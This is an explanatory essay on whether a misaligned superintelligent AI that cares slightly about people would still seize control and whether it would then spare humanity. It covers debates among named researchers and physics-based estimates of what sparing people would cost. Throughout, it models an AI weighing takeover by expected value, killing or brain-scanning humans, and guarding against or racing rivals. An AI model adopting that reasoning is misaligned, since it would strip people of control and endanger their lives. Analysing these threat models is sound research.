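# Would an AI that cares a little about humans still take control? Small concern against cosmic resources

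## The two choices in dispute: taking control and sparing humans

An artificial intelligence more capable than any human might mostly want things that have little to do with people but still care about people a little. Researchers who study this risk disagree about whether so small a concern could keep the AI from taking control of the world and, if it did take control, whether the concern would keep people alive.

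Suppose an AI wants as much machinery as possible to search for large prime numbers. Other things being equal, it would rather people lived, and lived well, but it would give up only a little of its search for their sake. While humans still hold power, it faces the takeover choice, which is whether to try to seize control or accept the status quo, meaning whatever position and resources it would have if it never tried. If it tries and wins, it faces the sparing choice, which is whether to leave the defeated people alive in conditions they would accept or use up their habitat along with everything else it turns into machines.

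One argument for expecting a takeover attempt is that control would give the AI the use of nearly everything a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach, far more than it would have under any arrangement humans would grant. A modest concern for people would be too weak to outweigh that gain, so the AI would still try to take control.

The argument that the AI would spare humans is different. Keeping people alive would take perhaps a billionth of the resources the AI had gained, so even a tiny concern for them would be enough for it to let them live.

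The grim conclusion, that an AI would take control, and the hopeful one, that it would spare humans, can both be true of the same AI. Suppose, for illustration, that full control is worth 1,000 units to the AI, the status quo is worth 10, and a failed attempt, after which humans would delete it, is worth nothing. The AI thinks it has a one in ten chance of winning. The usual way to compare a gamble with a sure thing is by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The attempt has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100, ten times the value of the status quo.

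If the AI also cares about people, and counts the death of all humans as a loss of 5 units, it still tries to take control. Even if it assumed that everyone would die whether it won or lost, trying would be worth 95 units, against 10 for not trying. If it wins and can spare people by giving up 1 unit, it does so to avoid losing 5. The same concern is too small to outweigh the 90 units at stake in the takeover choice, but large enough to outweigh the 1 unit given up to spare people.

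The two choices also interact, which makes the hopeful argument less comforting. Suppose the AI cares much more about humans and counts the death of all of them as a loss of 200. If it expected a takeover to kill everyone, it would not attempt one. But if it could foresee that it would spare people after winning, at a loss of 1 unit, and the attempt itself killed nobody, the attempt would again be worth about 100 and the AI would go ahead. Being able to spare people at such a small loss removes one of its reasons for restraint. It might still hold back if it objected to something other than death, such as people losing control over their own future.

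### Misalignment, takeover and resources

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from what its developers and users intend. The prime-hunting AI is misaligned if its developers wanted, say, a research assistant. Small mismatches are common and mostly harmless, so writers on takeover tend to reserve the word for serious cases. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, applies it to AIs that go egregiously against their developer's intentions and that no other group of humans controls. He defines a takeover as such AIs seizing effectively all power. This excludes AIs that gain power by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deal. Those AIs have improved their position, so they have less reason to attempt a takeover.

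Sparing humans also needs a definition, because keeping a person's body alive is not enough. Greenblatt counts a person as dead if the AI turns them into an extremely different person without their informed consent, for instance by rewiring their brain to approve of the AI. He does not count it as death if the AI scans a person's brain and runs it as software, provided the person agrees or would agree on reflection.

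Cosmic resources are all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. They are limited because the universe's expansion is accelerating, and most distant galaxies are already out of reach. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, citing a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. The stakes in both choices are measured as shares of this total, so leaving the Earth alone, which sounds like an enormous sacrifice on a human scale, can mean giving up only a tiny fraction.

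An AI that only wants prime numbers could still have a use for galaxies, because some things are useful for almost any goal. This idea is now known as instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of it in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An agent that wants primes can build more computers if it has more matter and energy, and an agent that wants to cure diseases or cover the Earth in statues would find the same resources useful. None of these agents needs to love power for its own sake. As *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains, power and resources raise the probability that an agent achieves its final goals, and an AI that dominated humanity could pursue those goals without human interference.

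Instrumental convergence establishes that control would be useful to the AI, but not that the AI would do what it takes to get it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of money, which is useful to nearly everyone. The author still would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because the author also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI takeover, argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* that an AI's incentive depends partly on its attitude to the acts a takeover would require, and that something like a moral prohibition on those acts could play an important part. The prime-hunting AI has no such prohibition, only a small preference that people do well. The argument about the takeover choice is that this preference, unlike a firm refusal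 to rob banks, can be outweighed by a larger one.

### Who holds which view

The best-known dispute in this area assumes that an AI has taken control and is almost entirely about whether it would then spare humans. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy them, since it could use the energy of the Sun and of living things for other purposes. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its light, for example, the Earth would freeze. Greenblatt, on the other side of the dispute, also expects every human to die if AIs held all power and had no motive of any kind to keep humans alive, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. The two sides disagree about what an AI with a slight motive to keep humans alive would do.

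Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group that has warned about AI for two decades, and Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it. Both believe humans would not be spared. The website for their book has a page titled *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, where their answer begins "Not in the way that matters." They think an AI might well acquire some faintly humanlike preferences, but that very few kinds of slight caring would leave actual people living lives they wanted. On a companion page, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They are not completely certain, and compare themselves to someone who sees a friend lifting a vial of poison and shouts that it will kill them.

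Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks that humans would quite possibly be spared. So do the researcher Carl Shulman and Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Replying under Soares's post, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths at more like 50% than 99%, and Shulman agreed with him almost entirely. In his 2025 notes, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill around half of the people then alive, averaged across the ways it might go, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. These are personal estimates not based on data, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. Part of his estimate comes from the risk that the AI kills many people while taking control, which a small concern for humans would do little to prevent.

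Christiano and Greenblatt are more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares about human survival, but neither thinks a takeover would be acceptable. In a comment on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Christiano wrote that takeover "should be strongly avoided" and would probably be a mistake even if it did not kill billions. Greenblatt notes that survivors would still have lost power over their own future, and that the future as a whole would probably be much worse. Nesov treats this as a distinct outcome, "permanent disempowerment", in which humanity lives on, possibly in comfort, with a tiny share of the cosmic resources and no prospect of more. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that a tragedy on a cosmic scale, so the two camps largely agree on how bad it would be for humanity to lose control of the future.

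Shulman, Soares and Greenblatt disagree about how much it matters whether humans would survive a takeover. Shulman argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them that death is nearly certain, if it isn't, would mislead them about what they care about most. He compared it to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everybody. Soares rejected the charge. He replied that he cares mainly about how good the universe's future turns out to be, and that he suspects many people who profess to care only about their own circle would find on reflection that they were wrong. Greenblatt thinks the answer should change few decisions, since a takeover that kills a quarter of humanity is nearly as urgent to prevent as one that kills nine in ten. That seems right about whether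 to prevent takeover, but it does not settle Shulman's point about honesty towards the public.

### The exchange from 2022 to 2025

The arguments appeared mostly as blog posts and comments, many of them on the online forum LessWrong. In October 2022 Soares published a post on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. It addressed the hope that an AI would leave humanity a few stars as part of a tacit bargain. *But why would the AI kill us?* followed in 2023 and drew the replies from Christiano and Shulman. Greenblatt also commented there, at first putting the chance that a takeover kills literally everyone at about one in three, and later lowering his estimates. Christiano repeated his objection under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* and debated it at length with Soares, who shifted a little towards thinking that an AI might keep existing humans and warp them to suit its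 preferences instead of killing them.

In September 2024 Yudkowsky responded to a cruder claim, common among enthusiasts for faster AI development, that superintelligent AIs would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. His reply, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), began as a Twitter thread. In an addendum he explained that he was refuting only that claim, which concerned AIs that do not care about humans, and that the case against AIs caring was a different and longer argument. Readers who knew the 2023 exchange still used the piece to reopen the question of whether AIs might care slightly.

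Yudkowsky and Soares set out their full case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said superhuman AI would kill us all if people build it with anything like present methods and understanding. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists critiques of the book by Carlsmith, the philosopher Will MacAskill and others. Greenblatt released his notes during that discussion, but he had first written them to answer someone who thought a takeover would be much less deadly than he did.

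## What control would gain and what sparing humans would cost

We can use physics to roughly estimate both the gain from a takeover and the cost of sparing humans. The gain depends on how much of the universe an AI could reach from Earth. The cost, c, is the share of those cosmic resources the AI would lose by sparing humans. If it would end up with R resources after wiping people out and a smaller amount S after sparing them, then c = (R − S) / R. If c is one billionth, the AI would finish with 99.9999999% of what it could have had.

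### How much an AI could reach

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Ord calculated that a beam of light leaving Earth today could reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. He calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it holds between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars and about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds up to 20 billion because the count is uncertain. It contains less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can observe today. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble telescope's deep images are already outside it, according to *The Expanding Universe* (2025).

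Spacecraft are slower than light. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how many galaxies small self-copying probes could reach if they set off now and coasted. The totals were about 116 million at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and 4.13 billion at 99%. Nesov uses the last figure. It is lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies and partly because their fastest probes cover about 13 billion light years instead of 16.5 billion.

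Armstrong and Sandberg also estimated what the launches would require. In their scenario, automated factories dismantle the planet Mercury and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The factories start with one square kilometre of solar panels, use the energy from each new collector to build more, and use up the planet in 31 years. In the most demanding of the main designs, about six hours of the swarm's power would then send probes to every galaxy within reach. This assumes that a 30-gram machine could land on an asteroid in another galaxy and build copies of itself, which no one yet knows how to do. With 500-tonne machines, the same launches could take 11,400 years of the swarm's power.

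Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, by Ord's estimate, and all the stars in the affectable universe give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, or about 3 × 10³³ times as much. If humans permanently offered the AI the entire Solar System, it would have one star out of at least 10²¹. However, an AI that valued each extra star less than the last might not care much about the difference.

These totals are upper limits. Ord notes that about 98% of the matter in the affectable universe is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas so thinly spread between galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. He also does not account for the possibility that alien civilisations already occupy part of the region.

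### Sunlight and food

The cost of sparing humans starts with the light that the Earth needs. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled Earth's distance, d, it is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius. With d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres and r = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, the share it intercepts is

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

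or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky gives almost exactly this figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He and Soares repeat it on a page of their book's website, *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, although the percentage they print next to it is a hundred times too high.

The 4.5 parts in 10 billion are a share of one star's light, which is different from c, though the two are easy to confuse because both are around a billionth or less. Leaving Earth its sunlight forever would use less than one part in 10³⁰ of cosmic resources.

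Feeding people would take much less than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth and two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. But people need more than food to live well, so a fairer allowance is humanity's present power use, about 1,500 watts per person, or three parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

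Yudkowsky and Soares do not dispute that the energy is trivial, but they point out that refusing to use up the Earth would also slow the AI down.

### The cost of delay

An AI that had just taken over would have most of its factories and computers on Earth, and the fastest way to build more would wreck the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares mention boiling the oceans to cool computers and turning the planet's rock into probes. Even without such extremes, the energy that industry uses on a planet ends up there as heat, and *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) examines the limit this imposes. If humanity's power use doubled fourteen times, industry would release about as much heat as the Earth now receives from the Sun. An AI economy that doubled every month would get there in little more than a year. To keep people alive, the AI would have to move its growth into space earlier than it otherwise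 would, or pause it for long enough to get them somewhere safe.

Christiano and Greenblatt both think this delay is the main thing an AI would lose by sparing humans. Christiano guessed in his 2023 reply to Soares that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI by closer to a month than a year. He thought the delay would be hours or days if growth were as explosive as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, which he finds implausible. Greenblatt estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

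By Ord's figures, each year of delay shrinks the radius of the affectable universe, 16.5 billion light years, by about one light year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the share of cosmic resources lost each year is about 3 / 16.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies.

| Delay | Share of cosmic resources lost | Galaxies lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
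| 2 days | about 1 trillionth | one sixtieth |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion | one quarter |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion | 3 |
| 5 years | 1 billionth | 15 |
| 100 years | 1 part in 50 million | 300 |

The fractions of a galaxy are averages. Galaxies become unreachable a whole group or cluster at a time, so the AI would usually lose none by waiting a month and occasionally lose many. It would have to wait about 50 million years to lose 1% of the total.

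Christiano guessed that sparing humans would use up between a trillionth and a billionth of the AI's resources overall, which corresponds to a delay of between two days and five years. Greenblatt's figure is "well less than one billionth". Slower probes would hardly change these shares, since Ord found that the proportion lost is about the same at any speed above 2% of the speed of light. If only 4 billion galaxies are within reach, the AI would lose less than one galaxy per year of delay, but that is still about one part in 5 billion.

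A delay also leaves stars burning with nobody collecting their light. Ord thinks this need not matter much, because a star radiates less than 0.1% of its mass as light. Dropping matter into a black hole would release 5.7% of the matter's mass as light, so an AI that could do this would have far more energy than it had missed in starlight.

Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt derives the one-month figure, but Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule gives a rough way to test it. Suppose an AI willing to consume the Earth could build its swarm instantly, while an AI that spared the Earth had to spend the full 31 years dismantling Mercury. The second AI would lose about six billionths of cosmic resources, or just under a hundred galaxies, which is six times the top of Christiano's range. This estimate is deliberately high, because consuming the Earth would take time too. If the probes were heavy and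 slow to launch, both AIs would lose time, so the difference between them, which is what c measures, need not grow.

All of these figures depend on dark energy, the unexplained component of the universe that drives its accelerating expansion. Ord assumes that its density stays constant. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, there would be no fixed limit on the number of galaxies within reach, and a year's delay would not put any of them permanently out of range. If it strengthened instead, expansion could eventually tear galaxies and planets apart, so an AI would have less time and would lose more by delaying. Recent data from DESI, an instrument that maps the positions of galaxies, suggest that dark energy is changing. *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (2025) found that most combinations of data favour change at 3 sigma or less, and some at up to 3.8. Physicists usually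 want 5 sigma, a one in 3.5 million chance of a fluke, before they announce a discovery (UC Santa Cruz, 2025). Ord's conclusions would still hold if the change were moderate, because only a finite number of galaxies is within reach as long as the expansion keeps accelerating.

### Three ways of keeping people alive

Greenblatt ranks the ways an AI could keep people alive by how much they would delay it. Leaving the Earth intact would delay the AI most. Moving people into shelters while industry ruined the planet around them would delay it less, and scanning their brains and keeping them only as software would delay it least.

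He thinks that even leaving the Earth intact would probably lose the AI less than a billionth of the cosmic resources. In the discussion under his notes, he estimated that doing more of the early growth in space to avoid destroying the Earth would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one. A three-year delay would put about ten galaxies out of its reach. One commenter suspected that starting from the Moon and Mercury would be much slower than starting from the Earth, and neither of them had done a detailed calculation.

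The shelter plan would let the AI expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build refuges for everyone. It would then pause if conditions outside were about to become deadly, move people in, and resume expanding. Greenblatt guessed that this would take less than a year and probably less than a month.

For brain scanning, the delay is the time needed to reach people and scan them before they die. Greenblatt estimates in his notes that this would mean giving up perhaps a trillionth of the available cosmic resources, which matches a delay of about two days. He is unsure how much more it would take to keep people physically alive, and said in the discussion that it might be about the same as scanning them or up to a thousand times more.

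An AI willing to give up a trillionth of its resources for people, but not a billionth, might scan everyone and boil the oceans. It would not have spared anyone who, on reflection, would still object to being scanned.

Once the AI had accepted the delay, it could be generous to humanity while giving up little more. A month's delay would lose the AI at least 17 billion stars on average, using the low end of Ord's star count, and letting humanity keep one star would add only one to that loss.

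### Living inside a Dyson swarm

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would be hard to maintain a small gap in the swarm to let sunlight reach the Earth. Collectors closer to the Sun would orbit faster than the Earth does. At Mercury's distance they would go round in 88 days, so they would repeatedly pass between the Earth and the Sun, and each one would have to fold up or turn edge-on as it passed. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which would overheat the Earth unless the AI directed it elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares think that preserving the Earth is probably possible but would take effort.

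A Dyson swarm outside the Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach the Earth but would still trap heat. Peters (2025) calculated the temperatures for a sphere of solar panels in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a complete sphere would warm the Earth by 140 degrees Celsius. Peters found that a partial swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun could collect 4% of the Sun's power while warming the Earth by less than 3 degrees. Its panels would cover 22% of the sphere at that distance, pv magazine reports. Even this swarm would warm the Earth about as much as the global warming now under way.

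Limiting an AI to 4% of the Sun's power would barely delay its colonisation of the universe. If it ran Armstrong and Sandberg's most demanding launch on the power of Peters's partial swarm, the launch would need about two days of power instead of six hours. By Ord's arithmetic, the AI would lose about a trillionth of cosmic resources by waiting the extra time. Giving up the other 96% of the Sun's power forever would be a smaller loss than losing one star.

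The construction time is the weaker part of this estimate. Peters's swarm needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, which is more than all the silicate rock in Mercury by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures. The AI would have to get the rest from other bodies in the Solar System, which could delay it by much longer than two days. It could reduce the difficulty by using other materials, since Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors are mostly iron, or by putting people in shelters with artificial light and cooling. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the AI would lose something by sparing the Earth. But the engineering problems would have to delay the AI by 5,000 years to raise that loss to even a millionth.

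### Guarding against the survivors

Surviving humans might sabotage the AI or build another one to compete with it. Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing people would be much easier than building a surveillance system able to catch every attempt. Shulman replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that the guards would use little energy compared with what people need to live.

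Shulman gave no figures, but his conclusion holds even on a generous estimate. If guarding each person took 10,000 watts, a hundred times what the human body uses, guarding 8 billion people would take 80 trillion watts. That is about two parts in 10 trillion of the Sun's output, and a far smaller share of the resources of 10²¹ stars.

The more serious possibility is that the guards fail. If sparing humans delays the AI by d years, and leaves a probability p that they later cost it everything, then approximately

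c = d / 5,000,000,000 + p.

A one-in-a-billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humans would be as bad for the AI, on average, as a five-year delay. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep that chance far lower using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

The estimate of a billionth or less assumes that the AI is already safe from humans. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity might face a one in a thousand chance of being overthrown by the people it spared. Sparing them would then reduce its expected gain by a thousandth, as much as a delay of 5 million years would. Christiano accepted that a weak AI might find killing most people the easiest way to win.

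### Rivals and impatience

Competition between AIs could also make an AI lose much more by sparing humans. A few days of delay barely affect how much the AIs will eventually own in total, but they can greatly affect which of them owns it. Suppose two equally powerful AIs are racing to claim the Solar System's resources, and each doubles its industry every week. If one pauses for four weeks to move people into shelters, the other's industry grows to sixteen times the size. If they then divide everything in proportion to size, the AI that paused gets about 6% instead of 50%. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. The problem would disappear if the AIs could agree to protect humans and trust each other to keep the agreement.

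An impatient AI would also lose more from delay. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a one-month delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of whatever it hoped to gain, 50 million times the share a patient AI would lose. However, Greenblatt points out that impatience also makes takeover less attractive and a deal with humans more attractive. Most galaxies are at least millions of light years away, so at a discount of 1% a year they would be worth practically nothing to such an AI.

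### A billionth of an enormous amount

Even a patient AI with no rivals would give up an enormous amount in absolute terms to spare humans. A billionth of Ord's affectable universe is about 20 galaxies, containing between a trillion and 100 trillion stars. In a comment on Greenblatt's notes, one critic objected that even a single galaxy of a hundred billion suns would be extremely useful for the AI's other goals. An AI with a slight preference for human survival might well prefer the galaxy.

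Ord considers the same losses for a human civilisation deciding when to set out, and he concludes that for most purposes the fraction lost is what matters. He suggests that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a successful start by one part in 5 billion. That reasoning suits an agent that wants as much as possible of a single thing and is choosing how to get it. An AI deciding whether to spare humans would be weighing galaxies against something else it cares about, and the form of its concern for people would determine whether it counted the loss as a billionth of the total or as 20 galaxies.

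## What a small concern for humans can mean

If sparing humans meant giving up 20 galaxies, an AI might lose only a billionth of what it could have had. People who accept both figures still disagree about what the AI would do, largely because "cares a little" can describe several different motives.

Let w, the weight an AI puts on humans, be the largest share of cosmic resources it would give up to have humans alive and well. After taking control, the AI would spare people if w were greater than c, the share it would lose by sparing them. If c is a billionth, a w of two billionths is enough.

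An AI with a fixed-price concern would give up at most a fixed amount of whatever else it wants for the sake of humans. The prime-hunting AI might give up at most as much searching as a million stars could power. If it could reach 10 million stars, w would be a tenth. If it could reach 10²¹, w would be one part in a million billion. The AI cares about people equally in both cases, but w is that fixed amount divided by the total, so it shrinks as the total grows.

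An AI with a fixed-share concern would give up the same fraction of its resources no matter how large they were, so its w is constant by definition.

An AI might also have several drives, only one of which concerns people, and act on something like a bargain among them. Whether its w shrinks depends on the terms of the bargain. Finally, an AI might follow a rule against harming people and not trade that rule off against its other aims in the ordinary way. w is a poor description of such an AI because it measures how much an AI would give up for an outcome.

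### One death against a thousand per star

A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave an example of an AI that places a fixed value on each human life. For this AI, killing a living person counts as −1, while a star counts as +1,000 if the AI uses it and +10 if humans do. Because the AI values its own use of a star a hundred times more, it would give people only what they needed to stay alive and be plausibly happy. Killing everyone would count as −8 billion, which the reader noted is much more than the solar system is worth to the AI and much less than all the reachable stars are worth.

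The AI would not kill everyone to get the Sun, because the Sun counts only 1,000 and the deaths count 8 billion. It can have the Sun anyway after a short wait. But sparing people delays the AI, and the delay means it reaches fewer galaxies. At 1,000 per star, a galaxy of 100 billion stars counts 100 trillion, which is 12,500 times as much as all the deaths. If sparing humans meant losing a single galaxy, the AI would kill them.

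This AI would not accept even a month's delay. By Ord's figures, a delay of a month loses a quarter of a galaxy on average, which is worth 25 trillion to it, or about 3,000 times the size of the −8 billion. With 20 billion such galaxies in reach, its w is four parts in a million billion, and the longest delay it would accept is about ten minutes.

The reader offered these numbers to show how an AI might slow its industrial expansion to avoid killing people, but they do not show that. The AI would have to value each person at about three stars to accept a month's delay, and at 250 stars to give up a full billionth of cosmic resources. It sounds strange to describe an AI that values people this much as caring only a little about them.

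If the same AI had a fixed-share concern of one millionth, it would give up 20,000 galaxies to keep people alive. That is equivalent to a delay of 5,000 years, so it would readily accept a one-month delay. Spread over 8 billion people, its concern comes to 250,000 stars each. People could describe either this concern or one that counts a death as a thousandth of a star as slight, though the two differ by a factor of 250 million.

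The difference between the two forms of concern grows with the AI's resources. If its probes were slow and could reach only a million galaxies, it would still lose about the same share to a year's delay.

| Concern | 1 million galaxies in reach | 20 billion galaxies in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price: −1 per death, +1,000 per star | w is 8 parts in 100 billion; accepts up to 5 months' delay | w is 4 parts in a million billion; accepts up to 10 minutes' delay |
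| Fixed share: one millionth | accepts up to 5,000 years' delay | accepts up to 5,000 years' delay |

With slow probes, the AI willing to give up only a fixed amount of resources for humans would wait a month to get people into shelters. If it worked out how to build fast probes before people were inside, it would have 20,000 times as much to gain and would let them die.

### Peaches and apples

The LessWrong critic who pointed out how useful a single galaxy would be to an AI was making a more general objection to Greenblatt, that it is a fallacy to go from "slight caring" to a slight percentage of resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 just eats peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time. Even someone who liked some variety might be satisfied with their five favourite fruits and never get to apples, their tenth favourite.

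Greenblatt treated the cases in which a small motivation fails to protect people as exceptions, with a combined probability of around 20%. The critic thought that small motivations fail by default and matter only if the AI has some extra feature, such as strongly diminishing returns on everything else it wants or a drive for variety.

The fruit example assumes that each apple displaces a whole peach. If an apple displaced only a thousandth of a peach, the shopper would buy it, because five cents is more than half a cent. Similarly, an AI that places a low value on living humans still has reason to keep them if they are worth more to it than the part of a galaxy they displace. In the reader's example, they are worth far less.

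Greenblatt replied that an extremely small amount of motivation meant caring enough to allocate between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, and that he was not assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He agreed that an AI might prefer to preserve the Earth but not enough to give up galaxies for it, though he would call that a slight preference. He said an AI with the kind of caring he meant would still allocate its billionth after learning that it was extremely rich. He thought this kind was "pretty natural, though obviously not guaranteed."

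This reply makes part of his original claim true by definition. If a small motivation means a w above c, then a small motivation is enough for a patient AI with no rivals, and the remaining question is how likely an AI is to have one. In later comments Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that AIs intrinsically care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He thought payment from other agents who wanted humans to survive was a more likely reason for an AI to spare them.

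Another reader told Greenblatt that 35% seemed high but not crazy, and described two ways an AI could care without sparing anyone. It might want to give humans a small fraction of its resources, but also give similar fractions to a vast number of other things. If it split a millionth of its resources equally among a million causes, humans would get a trillionth, which corresponds to about two days' delay. Or it might choose the best use for each block of resources separately, and find every time that some other use was better than helping humans.

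### Whether a share is a human mistake

The critic did not accept Greenblatt's reply either. The critic wrote that caring in relative terms describes some common human behaviour well, and also minds that work like parliaments of smaller agents, but is "a bad fit for generic RL agents", meaning AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviours and penalises others. On this view, people budget in fixed shares partly because they are insensitive to scale and cannot feel the difference between one galaxy and 20. An advanced mind that could feel it, or simply did the multiplication, would see giving up 20 galaxies as an enormous loss.

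An AI can be willing to give up a fixed share of its resources to spare humans without making a mistake about scale, unlike someone who refuses a galaxy only because they cannot picture a hundred billion stars. Suppose an AI with total resources T values its future at the resources it ends up with if humans live, and at (1 − s) times those resources if it has killed them. If sparing humans means giving up a share c of its resources, then sparing them is worth (1 − c)T and killing them is worth (1 − s)T. The AI spares humans whenever s is greater than c, however large T is.

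This AI counts every galaxy correctly and gets twice as much value from twice the resources, so Greenblatt is right that his argument does not need diminishing returns. Oddly, the same eight billion deaths matter more to the AI the more galaxies it owns, as if the killing tainted everything it had. Few people would describe their own concern for others that way, but the preference is consistent, and greater intelligence would give the AI no reason to abandon it.

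The critic's reply is stronger as a prediction about training. Nothing obvious about reinforcement learning would lead an AI to multiply its other goals by a factor for human survival instead of adding a term for it, though it is also hard to see what would rule out multiplying. An AI willing to give up a fixed amount of resources for humans and one willing to give up a fixed share would make the same choices as long as the total stayed about the same size. No AI has had a galaxy's resources at its disposal during training, and its behaviour on small tasks would not reveal which kind of concern it had.

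Developers might deliberately train AIs to be insensitive to scale. *Would a scope-insensitive AGI be less likely to incapacitate humanity?*, a question posted after its author heard Anders Sandberg talk about "humble futures", asks whether roughly scale-insensitive goals would weaken an AI's incentive to disable humans. This seemed more tractable to the author than giving an AI human values in full. But the proposal concerns the AI's main goals, and these could be modest even if the AI didn't care about people at all.

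A third commenter thought that most AIs would prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, because humans are so central to the data that AIs learn from. An AI with a w of practically zero could have this preference, since keeping the humans takes no resources in that comparison. The commenter then estimated what humans would use in practice. If a minimally comfortable life requires 100 times a person's weight in matter, a person weighing 80 kilograms ties up eight tonnes. Rebuilt as the densest possible computer, that matter could do as much in one second as all existing computers could do in about 3 billion years. The commenter concluded that humans would not survive in physical form after a takeover. That does seem to follow if the AI would give up only a small, fixed amount of resources for humans. An AI willing to give up a fixed share of its resources would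 agree that the eight tonnes were valuable, but would compare them with the rest of the universe, which is worth more by the same reasoning.

### A bargain among drives

The critic's exception for parliaments of smaller agents is easiest to examine in a merger of two AIs, the first of which wants primes and the second of which wants people to live. Suppose that if they cannot agree, they will fight and the winner will take everything. Suppose the first AI is a million to one favourite, but the second would leave nothing for primes if it won. Fighting gives the first AI a one in a million chance of losing everything, while agreeing to spare humans loses it a billionth of everything for certain, so it agrees. The merged AI has a w of about a millionth, and the size of the universe makes no difference.

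If the AI that cares about people had only one chance in 10 billion of winning, the prime-hunter would refuse to guarantee human survival, because that would take a billionth of the resources, which is more than it risks by fighting. It would still accept a lottery that spared people with a probability of one in ten, because its average loss would be a tenth of a billionth, exactly what it risks by fighting. A concern too weak to guarantee people's survival could therefore still give them a chance, which a simple fixed price or fixed share would not.

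The timing of the bargain also matters. Suppose the two AIs merged before they knew how many stars they could reach, and agreed only that a living humanity was equal in value to a certain number of stars' worth of primes. That number would stay fixed, so the merged AI's w would shrink with every galaxy it discovered.

A single AI may not divide things among its drives like this. One commenter gave an even chance that AIs able to reason about their own goals would end up effectively maximising their strongest motivation, because pressure towards stable goals might lead one motivation to displace the others. In that case, a minor drive to protect people would disappear.

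The critic raised a related worry about AIs that choose partly at random. In Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of imperfect choice, an agent usually picks the option it values most but sometimes picks a lesser one, more often when the two are close in value. Such an AI might preserve the Earth 5% of the time if that took a single decision. If it took three separate decisions, with the same odds each time, the AI would preserve the Earth once in 8,000 attempts. An AI's quick answer about whether it would spare humans could therefore suggest far more concern than it would show over a long project.

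### Rules, and the gaps in them

An AI that would give up the entire universe before killing anyone has a w of 1 if w is taken literally, but it might still care very little about people. If its rule covered only killing, it might do nothing to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Its concern is limited by which harms it covers, not by the amount of resources the AI would give up.

Rules can also have limits. Many people who would never kill one person to save five might do it to save a million, and an AI's rule could similarly give way when enough galaxies were at stake. If the threshold were a few hundred galaxies, the AI would still spare people, since sparing them loses it perhaps 20.

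The distinction between killing people and letting them die as a side effect matters for an objection from the researcher John Clark Levin. He doubts Greenblatt's scenario in which AIs take power without much bloodshed and their industry then kills billions incidentally. He thinks the AI would need a "Goldilocks-level" preference for keeping humans alive, strong enough to make it choose a non-lethal takeover, which would probably be harder, but too weak to make it care about billions of deaths afterwards.

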